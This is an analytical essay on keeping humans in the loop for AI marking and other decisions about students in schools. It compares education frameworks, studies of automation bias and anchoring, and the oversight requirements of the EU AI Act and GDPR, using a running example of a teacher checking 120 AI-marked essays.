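# Keeping humans in the loop in school AI systems: what it requires and whether policies can enforce it

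## What it means for a person to stay in charge of a school AI system

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose marks, draft feedback, group students and warn staff about students who may fail. Education frameworks, exam regulators and laws mostly share the principle that software may support a judgement about a student, but a person should make it. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". The principle does not specify what the person has to do, what information they need to do it, or how anyone else would know that they had done it.

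Suppose a teacher has 120 essays to return, each marked out of 20. A marking tool has proposed a mark and a paragraph of comments for every essay, and the school requires a teacher to check each mark before students see it. Three teachers could follow that rule in quite different ways.

- The first opens the list of proposed marks and clicks "approve" 120 times. At ten seconds a click she finishes in 20 minutes, without having read an essay.
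- The second reads each essay with the proposed mark beside it and changes the mark where it looks wrong. At five minutes an essay this takes ten hours.
- The third hides the tool's output, reads the essay, writes down her own mark and only then looks. Where the two marks differ by more than a point or two, she reads again. This takes longer still, and the tool saves her little except the drafting of comments.

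The first two teachers use AI-first marking and the third uses human-first marking. Suppose one essay deserves 15 and the tool proposes 11. The first teacher sends out the 11. The third has already written down 15, so she rereads the essay when she sees the four-mark gap. The second teacher's mark is harder to predict, but with the 11 in view, she may well settle on 12 or 13.

All three could truthfully say that a human was in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase for this reason in *Humanwashing*. They compare its loose use to greenwashing because it makes a system seem safe without showing what the human did.

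### Where AI takes part in decisions about students

Marking is only one of the decisions at issue, and these decisions differ in who is harmed by a mistake and who can notice it.

| Decision | What the AI supplies | Who bears a mistake | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | A proposed score | The student, and classmates in the same ranking | The teacher before release; the student afterwards |
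| Written feedback | Draft comments | The student, who may revise in the wrong direction | The teacher; the student, if the comment plainly misreads the work |
| Placement in a set or track | A prediction of readiness | The student, perhaps for years | Teachers who know the student; parents |
| At-risk flags | A probability of failing or dropping out | Students with a false flag, and students the system misses | A tutor; the student only if someone mentions the flag |
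| Exam monitoring | Alerts about movement, sound or gaze | The student under suspicion | The invigilator who reviews the recording; the student |
| Misconduct findings | An estimate that AI wrote the text | The accused student | The student; a teacher who knows their writing |
| Learning paths | The next exercise, or a unit to repeat | The student, in time and motivation | The student, if the software allows it |
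| Course advice | A list of suggestions | The student, in later options | The student, who can ignore it; a counsellor |

Teachers use AI for some of these tasks more than others. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 per cent of 545 US teachers had used AI for their work. Of those users, 40 per cent had used it to create custom learning plans, and 15 per cent, or about 9 per cent of all teachers surveyed, had used it for grading or written feedback. Among teachers who had tried AI-detection software, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether students had done their own work. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* puts use for school reports in the United Kingdom at 39 per cent, based on figures from the survey service Teacher Tapp.

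Among teachers, AI use is more common than guidance on it. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in early 2026, in which 58 per cent had no guidance of any kind on AI for grading and feedback. Ipsos found that 23 per cent of teachers worked in a school with a formal policy on teachers' use of AI. In many schools, then, individual teachers must choose among the three ways of checking 120 essays themselves.

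### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has more than one origin, which explains some of the confusion about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can stop or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

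If the teacher responsible for the 120 essays is in the loop and falls ill on Thursday, the students wait for their marks. If she is on the loop, the tool's proposed marks go out on Friday anyway. Having a day to intervene does not put her in the loop, but a compulsory sign-off does on Baum and Laux's definition, however casually she gives it.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a further position, "over the loop", in which a person sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate. A head of department is over the loop when she allows the tool for Year 9 homework, forbids it for mock exams and checks the spread of marks each term. The European Union's 2019 guidelines include a related idea, "human in command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as people keeping ultimate authority over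 the system.

People who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them as the volume rises. Those who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time, and those who review averages are late to find harm to a single student. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend combining these three kinds of oversight according to the stakes.

Baum and Laux do not rank "in" above "on", even though the person in the loop touches every case. They treat someone whose click the process needs as a working part of it, and argue that oversight in the demanding sense requires a person who is prepared to watch the process from outside and correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed an AI's answers to students, adopts the same account and concludes that a gate passed as routine "supplies no oversight at all". One could dispute reserving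 the word "oversight" for the switch, but in practice the first teacher has been in the loop 120 times without overseeing anything.

The teacher in this case has two jobs, marking the essays and watching the tool for errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar case, a radiologist who uses AI to read scans and must also monitor its output, assess the risk of an error, decide whether to act and then change the report. The two jobs compete for the teacher's time, because checking for errors delays the return of the essays. Where one person has to do both, Baum and Laux suggest adding a second person at some distance who looks for patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to flag disagreements between the human and an independent benchmark.

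### Informing a decision and making it

*Closing the loop* (Ninaus and Sailer, 2022) describes three things a learning system can do with a pattern it has detected. It can inform the teacher, for example through a dashboard. It can inform the learner, who then decides what to do. Or it can act by itself, for instance by making a student repeat a unit. The case of the 120 essays is nominally the first kind, since the tool informs the teacher, who then decides.

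Whether they belong there in practice depends on what happens between the proposal and the final mark. Darapaneni and colleagues split an automated process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the decision stage, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex". If it was a reflex, they argue, whoever is accountable for the recommendation is also accountable for the decision.

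One simple way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the tool had proposed 15 instead of 11 for the same essay. The first teacher's final mark would also change from 11 to 15, so the tool made the decision. The third teacher's initial mark would not change. The second teacher's mark would probably move part of the way, which is not necessarily a fault, since a well-tested tool's proposal is evidence and a sensible marker may give it some weight. It becomes a problem if she would have followed almost any number. Data-protection law and England's exam rules each draw a line somewhere in this range, in their own terms.

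### Four conditions for an effective check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows the action is called for (epistemic access), is able to carry it out (self-control), and wants to (fitting intentions). They use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. In a school, a teacher's check therefore counts as oversight only if she is able to notice a wrong output, is free to change it, and has the time and reason to do so.

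Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The teacher has it if the 15 she types replaces the tool's 11 in the gradebook, but not if the next synchronisation restores the 11 or a coordinator reinstates the tool's marks by default. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective controls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. She does not need to be able to alter the software. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it may be enough that the person can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier.

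Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. A teacher whose screen shows marks and comments but no essays cannot tell the mistaken 11 from a correct one. She also needs a standard to check against. In the interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), six teachers accepted substantial AI help with checking quizzes, three restricted it and three excluded it. Those who accepted it and explained their conditions wanted the model to have a standard, such as the full rubric. An answer key settles most quiz questions, but an essay rubric leaves more to judgement. *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* (Han, 2026) cites research in which AI markers undervalued reasonable inferences beyond the text and rewarded work that was coherent but shallow. An essay worth 15 could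 get an 11 this way, and only someone who read it for its reasoning would notice.

Knowledge also takes time to acquire. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI grader. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. At that pace, the teacher would finish checking her 120 essays in half an hour.

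Self-control, in this account, is the capacity to decide on an action and follow through. Sleep deprivation can remove it, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A teacher marking essay 97 at eleven at night may have the essay, the rubric and a working edit box but take in nothing of the essay, so the mark goes unchecked even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the person has to want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. In schools, the motives are likely to be more ordinary. A teacher may mostly want to finish her marking. If she has to justify every change in writing but not an approval, she has a reason to approve, and Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect where people must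 file a report after an override. A teacher whose own appraisal depends on her class's results has a reason to correct harsh marks but not generous ones.

Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions together as the requirements for moral responsibility. So a school that puts the teacher's name on 120 marks without giving her the essays or the time to read them has not made her responsible for the marks in their sense. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who is blamed for a failure they lacked the authority or information to prevent.

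Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough. Their definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and they keep these terms vague on purpose because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. A glance may be enough for a weekly vocabulary quiz but not for a mark that decides a college place. That flexibility is reasonable in a theory, but anyone writing a school policy has to set the threshold themselves.

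### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect people who are neither lazy nor naive about computers. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to focus on something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". A teacher who finds the first 40 proposed marks sensible has some reason to skim the next 80, but number 85 may be wrong. A more accurate marking tool can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

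Anchoring is the tendency for a number a person has already seen to pull the number they then give towards it. It can affect even a careful reader, so it is a greater risk for the second teacher than for the first. Sterz and colleagues explain that an anchor makes people selectively aware of information that agrees with it. Having seen the 11, the teacher notices the weak conclusion and the missing quotation, overlooks the good inference in the middle, and gives a 12, feeling that she has judged for herself. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, observed the same pull in marking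 among Greek teachers who reviewed deliberately wrong marks.

### The teacher's oversight and the student's

So far, this section has discussed teachers overseeing the tool. Students also have an interest in controlling the guidance they receive and contesting the decisions others make about them. A school can support teachers' oversight and still neglect these student interests. The third teacher checks the tool about as well as anyone could, but her students may still not know that AI was involved or how to question a mark.

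The four conditions apply differently to the student than to the teacher. The student whose essay was wrongly given an 11 has a strong reason to want the mark corrected, and she knows what her middle paragraph was meant to argue. But she may never have seen the mark scheme, and she cannot change the gradebook. The teacher has the mark scheme and can change the grade, but has less at stake and is also responsible for 119 other essays.

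Software that sets learning paths may act on a learner directly, with no teacher in between. Ninaus and Sailer imagine an online course that wrongly rates a learner as not having understood a topic and automatically repeats the section. The learner is the first to know that this is a mistake, but can correct it only if the software has an option to decline the repeat. Their more serious example is a system that wrongly classifies a pupil as not ready for higher secondary education. That error may look like an ordinary placement to everyone except the pupil, who can contest it only after learning that a prediction played a part.

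## What education frameworks ask for and how to make it testable

The bodies that advise schools on AI disagree about how much of a decision a person must make, and much of their wording is too vague for a parent or inspector to tell whether a school has followed it. The frameworks discussed here are guidance or statements of principle, and do not bind schools as the EU AI Act or the rules of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, can.

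### How much human judgement each framework requires

TeachAI, an initiative whose school toolkit carries the names of Code.org, Digital Promise and three other education organisations, has the clearest requirement for human approval. The "Agency" principle in its 2023 text requires every AI-supported decision to allow human intervention and to "ultimately rely on human approval processes". The principle covers hiring and resource allocation as well as assessment and academic interventions.

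TeachAI states the idea in two other ways, which are not equivalent. It says AI should never be solely responsible for grading, which almost any human contribution would satisfy, perhaps even 120 clicks on "approve". It also asks for human evaluation before anyone makes, shares or acts on an AI-informed decision. The teacher who only clicks would fail this test if evaluating a mark means reading the essay, but TeachAI does not define "evaluation". A later edition, TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025), describes its sample wording as a starting point for discussion, not text to copy, so each district still has to decide what counts as approval. For suspected cheating, the 2023 text tells teachers not to use AI-detection software, because its accuracy is questionable, instead of relying on human review.

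*Human-Centered AI Guidance for K-12 Public Schools* (2024), from Washington State's Office of Superintendent of Public Instruction (OSPI), is less specific about individual decisions. Under its "Human-AI-Human" model, every use of AI starts with human inquiry and ends with human reflection and insight. The teacher with 120 essays could meet the first requirement just by setting the question and uploading the rubric. The model is therefore looser than human-first marking, since it lets a teacher read an essay with the tool's mark of 11 already on the screen. A teacher who clicks to accept that mark complies only if she has reflected on it, which nobody else can see.

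In *Five Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, a task force of the National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union in the United States, lists decisions that should never be based on AI data alone: staff evaluation, student assessment, placement, graduation, matriculation, discipline, diagnoses of any kind, and safety and surveillance. AI data may be one factor, but these decisions must rely "primarily" on people's expertise and judgement.

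"Primarily" is a stronger word than TeachAI's "not solely", but it is harder to check because it depends on how much weight a person gave something. One possible definition is that a mark does not rest primarily on the teacher's judgement if her mark would have risen by most of the difference had the AI proposed 15 instead of 11.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), which revise a 2022 edition, turn the principle into questions for teachers and school leaders. Teachers consider whether they can detect the AI's mistakes and adjust its proposals before a student uses them. The school considers who is responsible for validating the outputs and whether educators can override them. These questions are closer to the conditions for effective oversight than a simple requirement that someone approve the outputs, because they concern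 what the person can do. But the Commission adds that answering "no" does not necessarily rule out a tool, and may mean that the school should consult the supplier or add safeguards.

One of the Commission's scenarios shows what this allows. English teachers try out a model that gives students annotated suggestions on their essays within minutes. The Commission suggests they first ask whether they can review and adjust the output before a student uses it. They probably can't when a whole class submits at once, and the trial may go on anyway. The teachers would then be on the loop, checking for problems in feedback that students have already received.

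The Scottish Government's non-statutory guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, bars AI from making decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. The government developed it with the EIS teaching union, as Holyrood's *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom* (2026) reported in March. The guidance includes a checklist for administrative tasks, such as writing a pupil's progress report. One item is whether staff can oversee and validate the output well enough to guarantee accuracy and fairness. If the answer to any item is "no" or "don't know", staff should not use AI for that purpose. The guidance also gives examples of unacceptable use, including copying generic AI feedback without reviewing the pupil's work. This example is unusually concrete because it specifies what the reviewer has to look at.

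The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) describes AI as no substitute for professional judgement and recommends a "trust but verify" routine. Illinois Lawyer Now's *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance* (2026) quotes a more specific passage, under which AI should not independently determine special education eligibility, discipline, teacher evaluations, hiring or other high-stakes matters "without documented human review and district accountability processes". A documented review gives an outsider a record to ask for. Read literally, though, the passage would let AI determine the outcome as long as somebody documents a review, which is presumably not what the Board intended.

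UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, writes at a more general level. Its *AI and the future of education* is a volume of think pieces that deliberately includes divergent views and centres on the agency of learners and teachers. In 2025, the International Task Force on Teachers launched a related position paper, *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, at UNESCO's headquarters. Its stated aim is to maintain teachers' agency, dignity and professional autonomy, which is broader than having them review outputs. A teacher who approves every mark still loses some autonomy if she had no say in whether the school adopted the tool.

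Six of the frameworks compare as follows. "Empty" marks a point on which the text named in the first column sets no requirement.

| Text | Decisions covered | Who decides | At what point | Evidence of review | If no review took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeachAI, 2023 toolkit | Assessment, interventions, hiring, resources | Staff; teachers for grades | Before anyone makes, shares or acts on the decision | Empty | Empty |
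| OSPI, Human-AI-Human | Every use of AI | The person using the AI | At the start and the end | Left to district policy, which should require review of outputs | Left to district policy |
| NEA, Principle 1 | Staff evaluation; student assessment, placement and graduation; discipline; diagnosis; safety | Education professionals; for special education plans, the designated team | Empty | Empty | Empty |
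| European Commission, guiding questions | Any use in teaching, learning or school management | The responsible teacher, counsellor or school leader | Before a student uses the output, and during use | Empty | Further action may be needed, but use can continue |
| Scottish Government, guardrails and checklist | Any use in schools, including assessment and reports | Teachers and schools | Before using the tool, and before passing on feedback | Empty | No use of AI where staff cannot oversee it; empty for a decision already made |
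| Illinois, high-stakes passage | Special education eligibility, discipline, staff evaluation, hiring, other high-stakes decisions | A human reviewer, within district accountability processes | Before the determination | Documentation of the review | Empty |

The last column matters most to the student whose essay deserved 15. If the teacher sent out the mark of 11 without checking it, nothing in TeachAI's principles or Scotland's guardrails invalidates the mark or requires anyone to mark the essay again. In Scotland, her parents could complain through the school's ordinary process. In Illinois, they could ask for the documentation, at least if the mark counted as high-stakes. But Franczek's *New Artificial Intelligence Developments for Illinois Schools* points out that the state's guidance creates no binding mandates for districts.

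Idaho chose a rule that is easier to check. Its State Board of Education approved guidelines in August 2026 that bar educators from using AI to grade student work at any level, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho State Board of Education adopts new AI guidelines* (2026). An inspector enforcing this ban has to find out only whether a teacher used AI, while enforcing a requirement of human judgement means finding out how she used it. However, the ban also seems to stop a teacher from using AI as a second reader after she has written down her own mark.

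### Protecting the teaching relationship

Suppose the tool's marks and comments are good and the teacher confirms them with a quick but competent check. Over a year, she may still learn less about how her students argue, and they may notice that the comments weren't written by anyone who knows them. A test of whether the decisions are correct would miss both problems.

The NEA objects to this kind of loss and wants schools to reject AI tools that undermine the connection between students and educators, with no exception for accurate tools. The Illinois State Board of Education calls the interaction between teacher and student the centrepiece of teaching and learning. Scotland's government has a guardrail on human connection, and it objects to unreviewed AI feedback partly because it could harm the relationship between teacher and pupil.

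This aim can conflict with a demand for human approval. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop held in Germany in June 2025 with researchers from several disciplines. They argue that automating a task, even without human oversight, can increase people's agency if it frees time for something more valuable. If AI writes the feedback, for example, teachers could spend the time helping students use that feedback. A teacher who spends ten hours checking comments on 120 essays has ten fewer hours to talk to the students who wrote them. A school might reasonably prefer the conversations when the feedback is low-stakes, but the check seems more important for a mark that decides a college place, and in that case the school should pay for both if it can.

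A school cannot tell from any single mark whether a teacher's relationship with a student is suffering. To protect that relationship, the school needs a different measure from the ones it uses for decisions. It could, for example, count how many pieces of each student's writing a teacher reads in full each term.

### Six requirements that someone else can check

For decisions, a school can break the shared principle into six requirements that someone other than the reviewer can observe. Each mainly supports one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight.

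| Requirement | Condition it supports | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | Fitting intentions | One person's name against each decision before it takes effect |
| Sight of the student's work | Epistemic access | The essay and mark scheme on the same screen as the proposed mark |
| Power to change the output | Causal power | A changed mark that reaches the gradebook and stays there |
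| Enough time | Self-control | Allotted hours that cover the number of pieces at a realistic reading speed |
| A record | Fitting intentions | The AI's proposal, the final decision, the reviewer and the date |
| A route of appeal | Causal power | Notice that AI played a part, and a fresh decision on request |

**A named decision-maker.** The European Commission has schools ask who is responsible for reviewing and validating AI outputs. A useful answer is a person rather than "the English department", because someone who expects to explain a mark to a student has a reason to get it right. This is the easiest of the six requirements to meet, but on its own it only establishes who is to blame for a mistake.

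**Sight of the student's work.** Teachers must be able to see the student's work when they approve its mark. This rule comes from Scotland's example of feedback given without reviewing the pupil's work. An inspector can check it by asking to see the screen on which teachers approve marks. A system that shows only scores there fails the requirement, though displaying the essay doesn't prove that anyone read it.

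**Power to change the output.** TeachAI says that AI-supported decision-making must allow people to intervene. The quickest check is to change a mark in a trial record, wait for the systems to synchronise and see which mark appears on the student's report. A second check is that changing a mark takes no more steps than approving it.

**Enough time** is the requirement a school can check with arithmetic. Suppose it allots three hours to the 120 essays, or 90 seconds each. If a careful reading takes five minutes, three hours is enough for only 36 essays. The school then has to find seven more hours, choose which essays get a full reading, or admit that it isn't reviewing most of the marks. Time belongs under self-control because a teacher with 90 seconds per essay may intend to read each one properly and still be unable to.

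Time for review is also the requirement most likely to be cut, because it uses up the time saving that justified the tool. Viberg and colleagues warn that pressure for efficiency may push institutions towards full automation. The Scottish Government says that the use of AI that affects teachers' conditions of service is a matter for negotiation through established bodies, so in Scotland the hours for review may depend on an agreement with the unions as well as on the school's AI policy.

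**Each review should leave a record.** Illinois's call for documentation is the closest precedent. Reviewers have more reason to do the job well if they know a colleague may reopen the file. Approvals should require the same record as changes, or reviewers will be able to avoid paperwork by approving. The record should also include the AI's original proposal. Without it, nobody can later tell whether a teacher who gave a score of 12 reached it independently or slightly adjusted the AI's 11.

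A statement that someone carried out a review is much weaker evidence, as the Illinois guidance illustrates. NPR Illinois' *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were used for early drafts, and that the guidance disclosed this with a note that AI-generated information had been vetted outside of AI. Yet in the guidance's opening list of questions and answers, question 10 repeats question 7 word for word and has the same answer as question 11. The mistake may have nothing to do with AI, and it harms nobody, but a reader who had only the note would not have known about it.

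A log of how long teachers spend on each essay can easily become a tool for appraising them. One of Scotland's guardrails forbids using AI applications and their outputs to monitor or analyse teachers' performance, and the NEA opposes unnecessary surveillance of educators. Participants in the workshop that Viberg and colleagues describe also worried that oversight can reduce agency if it turns into excessive monitoring. A school could keep the log to check marks and the workload behind them, and agree with staff in advance not to use it in appraisals. Some teachers may not believe that promise, and a school that breaks it once will probably get worse records afterwards.

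**A route of appeal.** The European Commission asks whether students and parents know about the role of AI in decisions, and whether they can raise concerns or opt out where appropriate. The Scottish Government sends objections from parents and pupils through schools' existing procedures. Those procedures help with a wrong mark only if someone rereads the essay, preferably without seeing the 11. An appeal gives the student some of the causal power she otherwise lacks. It does little for students who don't know they have been undermarked, so it cannot replace the teacher's check.

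### Whether the human improves the outcome

A school could meet all six requirements and still produce marks no better than the tool's own. This is the main objection to "human in the loop" as a principle. Almost everyone can agree with the phrase because it does not specify when a person's involvement makes a decision better.

Some of the frameworks' own examples support the objection. TeachAI quotes a school district that compares AI to a GPS, which guides users but leaves them in control. A driver who obeys every instruction has the same kind of control as a teacher who approves every mark the AI suggests. The NEA cites a professor in Texas who threatened to fail an entire class after an AI detector wrongly flagged the students' work. A human was making that decision, but the professor believed the software. The NEA also cites an algorithm in Nevada that cut the number of pupils defined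 as "at risk" from 288,000 to 63,000 in a year, which made the rest ineligible for extra state funding. A person approving one pupil's classification at a time could easily have missed a change of that size.

Viberg and colleagues conclude that oversight is necessary but not sufficient for human agency. Their workshop's participants agreed that no single form of oversight is enough, and that it takes a combination of pedagogical, technical, subject and practical expertise. Few teachers grading essays alone have all of that. The report also cites research on meaningful human control, one condition of which is that people's responsibilities match their actual capacity for control. A rule that only requires a person in the loop may not ensure that match.

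The best defence of the frameworks has two parts, and the first is that human judgement serves purposes besides accuracy. The NEA wants professionals to weigh equity, access, human rights and the student's circumstances, and TeachAI wants staff to be ultimately responsible for decisions that AI assists. Even if a teacher's review left the average accuracy of the marks unchanged, students would have someone who could explain a mark and reconsider it. This is a good reason to involve a person. But the teacher who approved 120 marks unread could not tell the student why her essay got an 11, so the argument supports only review that leaves the teacher able to explain the mark.

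The other part of the reply is the rule in Scotland's checklist that staff should not use an AI tool if they do not know whether they can validate its output. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the tool. The rule answers the objection better than a general appeal to human judgement, because it makes ineffective review a reason to give up the tool. Its weakness is that staff assess their own ability. A teacher rarely finds out about the errors she missed, so she may sincerely but wrongly believe she can validate the output.

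## What the law and exam rules require

The European Union's AI Act, data-protection law and England's exam regulations are binding, unlike the frameworks, but they regulate different things. The AI Act covers how a supplier builds a tool and how a school uses it. Data-protection law covers decisions about an identifiable person, and exam regulation covers marks that count towards a qualification. The same 120 essays could fall under strict rules or almost none, depending on the country and on whether they are homework or coursework.

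### Which school uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education and vocational training, from nursery to university:

- deciding who gets access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the result steers what a student learns next
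- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to reach
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Software that proposes an essay mark or chooses a student's next unit from quiz results evaluates learning outcomes. A system that recommends a set or track belongs under the third heading. At-risk flags and course advice are less clearly covered, because the list does not name them and much depends on the purpose the supplier declares.

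General chatbots raise the same problem because their suppliers do not sell them as marking tools. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that officially adopts a chatbot to mark essays could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it has no means of providing.

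The Act also bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, it has barred schools from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam-monitoring software that flags a student as nervous would be illegal even if an invigilator carefully reviewed the alert.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the tool must do one of these things:

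- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Software that transcribes handwriting, files essays by class or polishes the wording of comments a teacher has already written would probably qualify. Software that proposes a mark probably would not, although its supplier could call the mark "preparatory", because the teacher sees it when deciding and it is meant to influence her.

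Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's marks against her usual grading pattern after she has finished marking, and flags possible inconsistencies. The same model might be high-risk when it proposes the mark but exempt when it only flags a mark the teacher has already given, which gives suppliers some reason to prefer human-first marking.

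However, the exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A regulator could therefore argue that software judging a named student's essay is profiling the student. If that argument succeeds, very little AI marking will be exempt from the high-risk rules.

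### What the supplier must build and what the school must do

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The supplier must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people, in proportion to the risk, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
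- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For the teacher with 120 essays, this means at least an explanation of where the tool tends to go wrong and a working way to replace the 11 with a 15. The Act does not require her to have read the essay. The system must enable her to stay aware of automation bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough for that, but she is not required to resist the bias. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, so one teacher is enough for a mark.

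Article 26 sets out the school's own duties as deployer. The school must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. Before introducing the tool, it must inform teachers and their representatives, because teachers will use it at work. It must tell students that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

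Competence and authority roughly match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, knowing that something is wrong and being able to change it. The list does not mention time. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough hours to read the essays, and this seems the more sensible reading, but a school that allots 90 seconds an essay breaks no explicit rule about time.

Article 26 also requires the school to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the school controls them. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result, but it has no equivalent requirement for marking. A log could therefore meet the Act's requirements without showing which teacher approved the 11 or whether she opened the essay.

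None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the additions and deletions within the full Act.

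Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to tools that reach the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state school would normally be covered by that deadline, though its status depends on national law, while a private school could go on using an unchanged tool indefinitely without meeting these duties. AI products rarely stay unchanged for long, so it will probably matter a great deal whether replacing the language model inside a marking tool counts as a significant design change, and suppliers will have an interest in saying that it does not.

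The amending regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to the regulation's preamble, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A school could meet the new requirement with a training session, even if the teachers who attended still could not spot a wrong mark. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, lists the existing prohibitions and the transparency duties that generally apply from 2 August 2026 among the parts of the Act that the amendment did not defer.

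### When a score counts as the decision

Data-protection law already applies to AI marking. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

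The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person sign off the machine's output. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to close this loophole in joint guidelines revised in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A teacher who approves 120 marks without opening an essay has the authority, and probably the competence, but she has not considered the data.

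In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information, treating the weighting of factors as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied the score and the bank decided whether to lend.

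The court rejected this. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know.

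For the 120 essays, the ruling makes the influence of the proposed mark matter more than the teacher's click. If the teacher approves everything, the proposed 11 is in practice the decision. If she reads each essay with the proposed mark in view and usually ends up within a point of it, a student could argue that she too draws strongly on the tool. That argument is weaker. In *SCHUFA*, the score came from a separate company that the applicant had no contract with, while a marking supplier usually processes data on the school's instructions. A teacher who has read the essay also has independent evidence, which the bank largely lacked.

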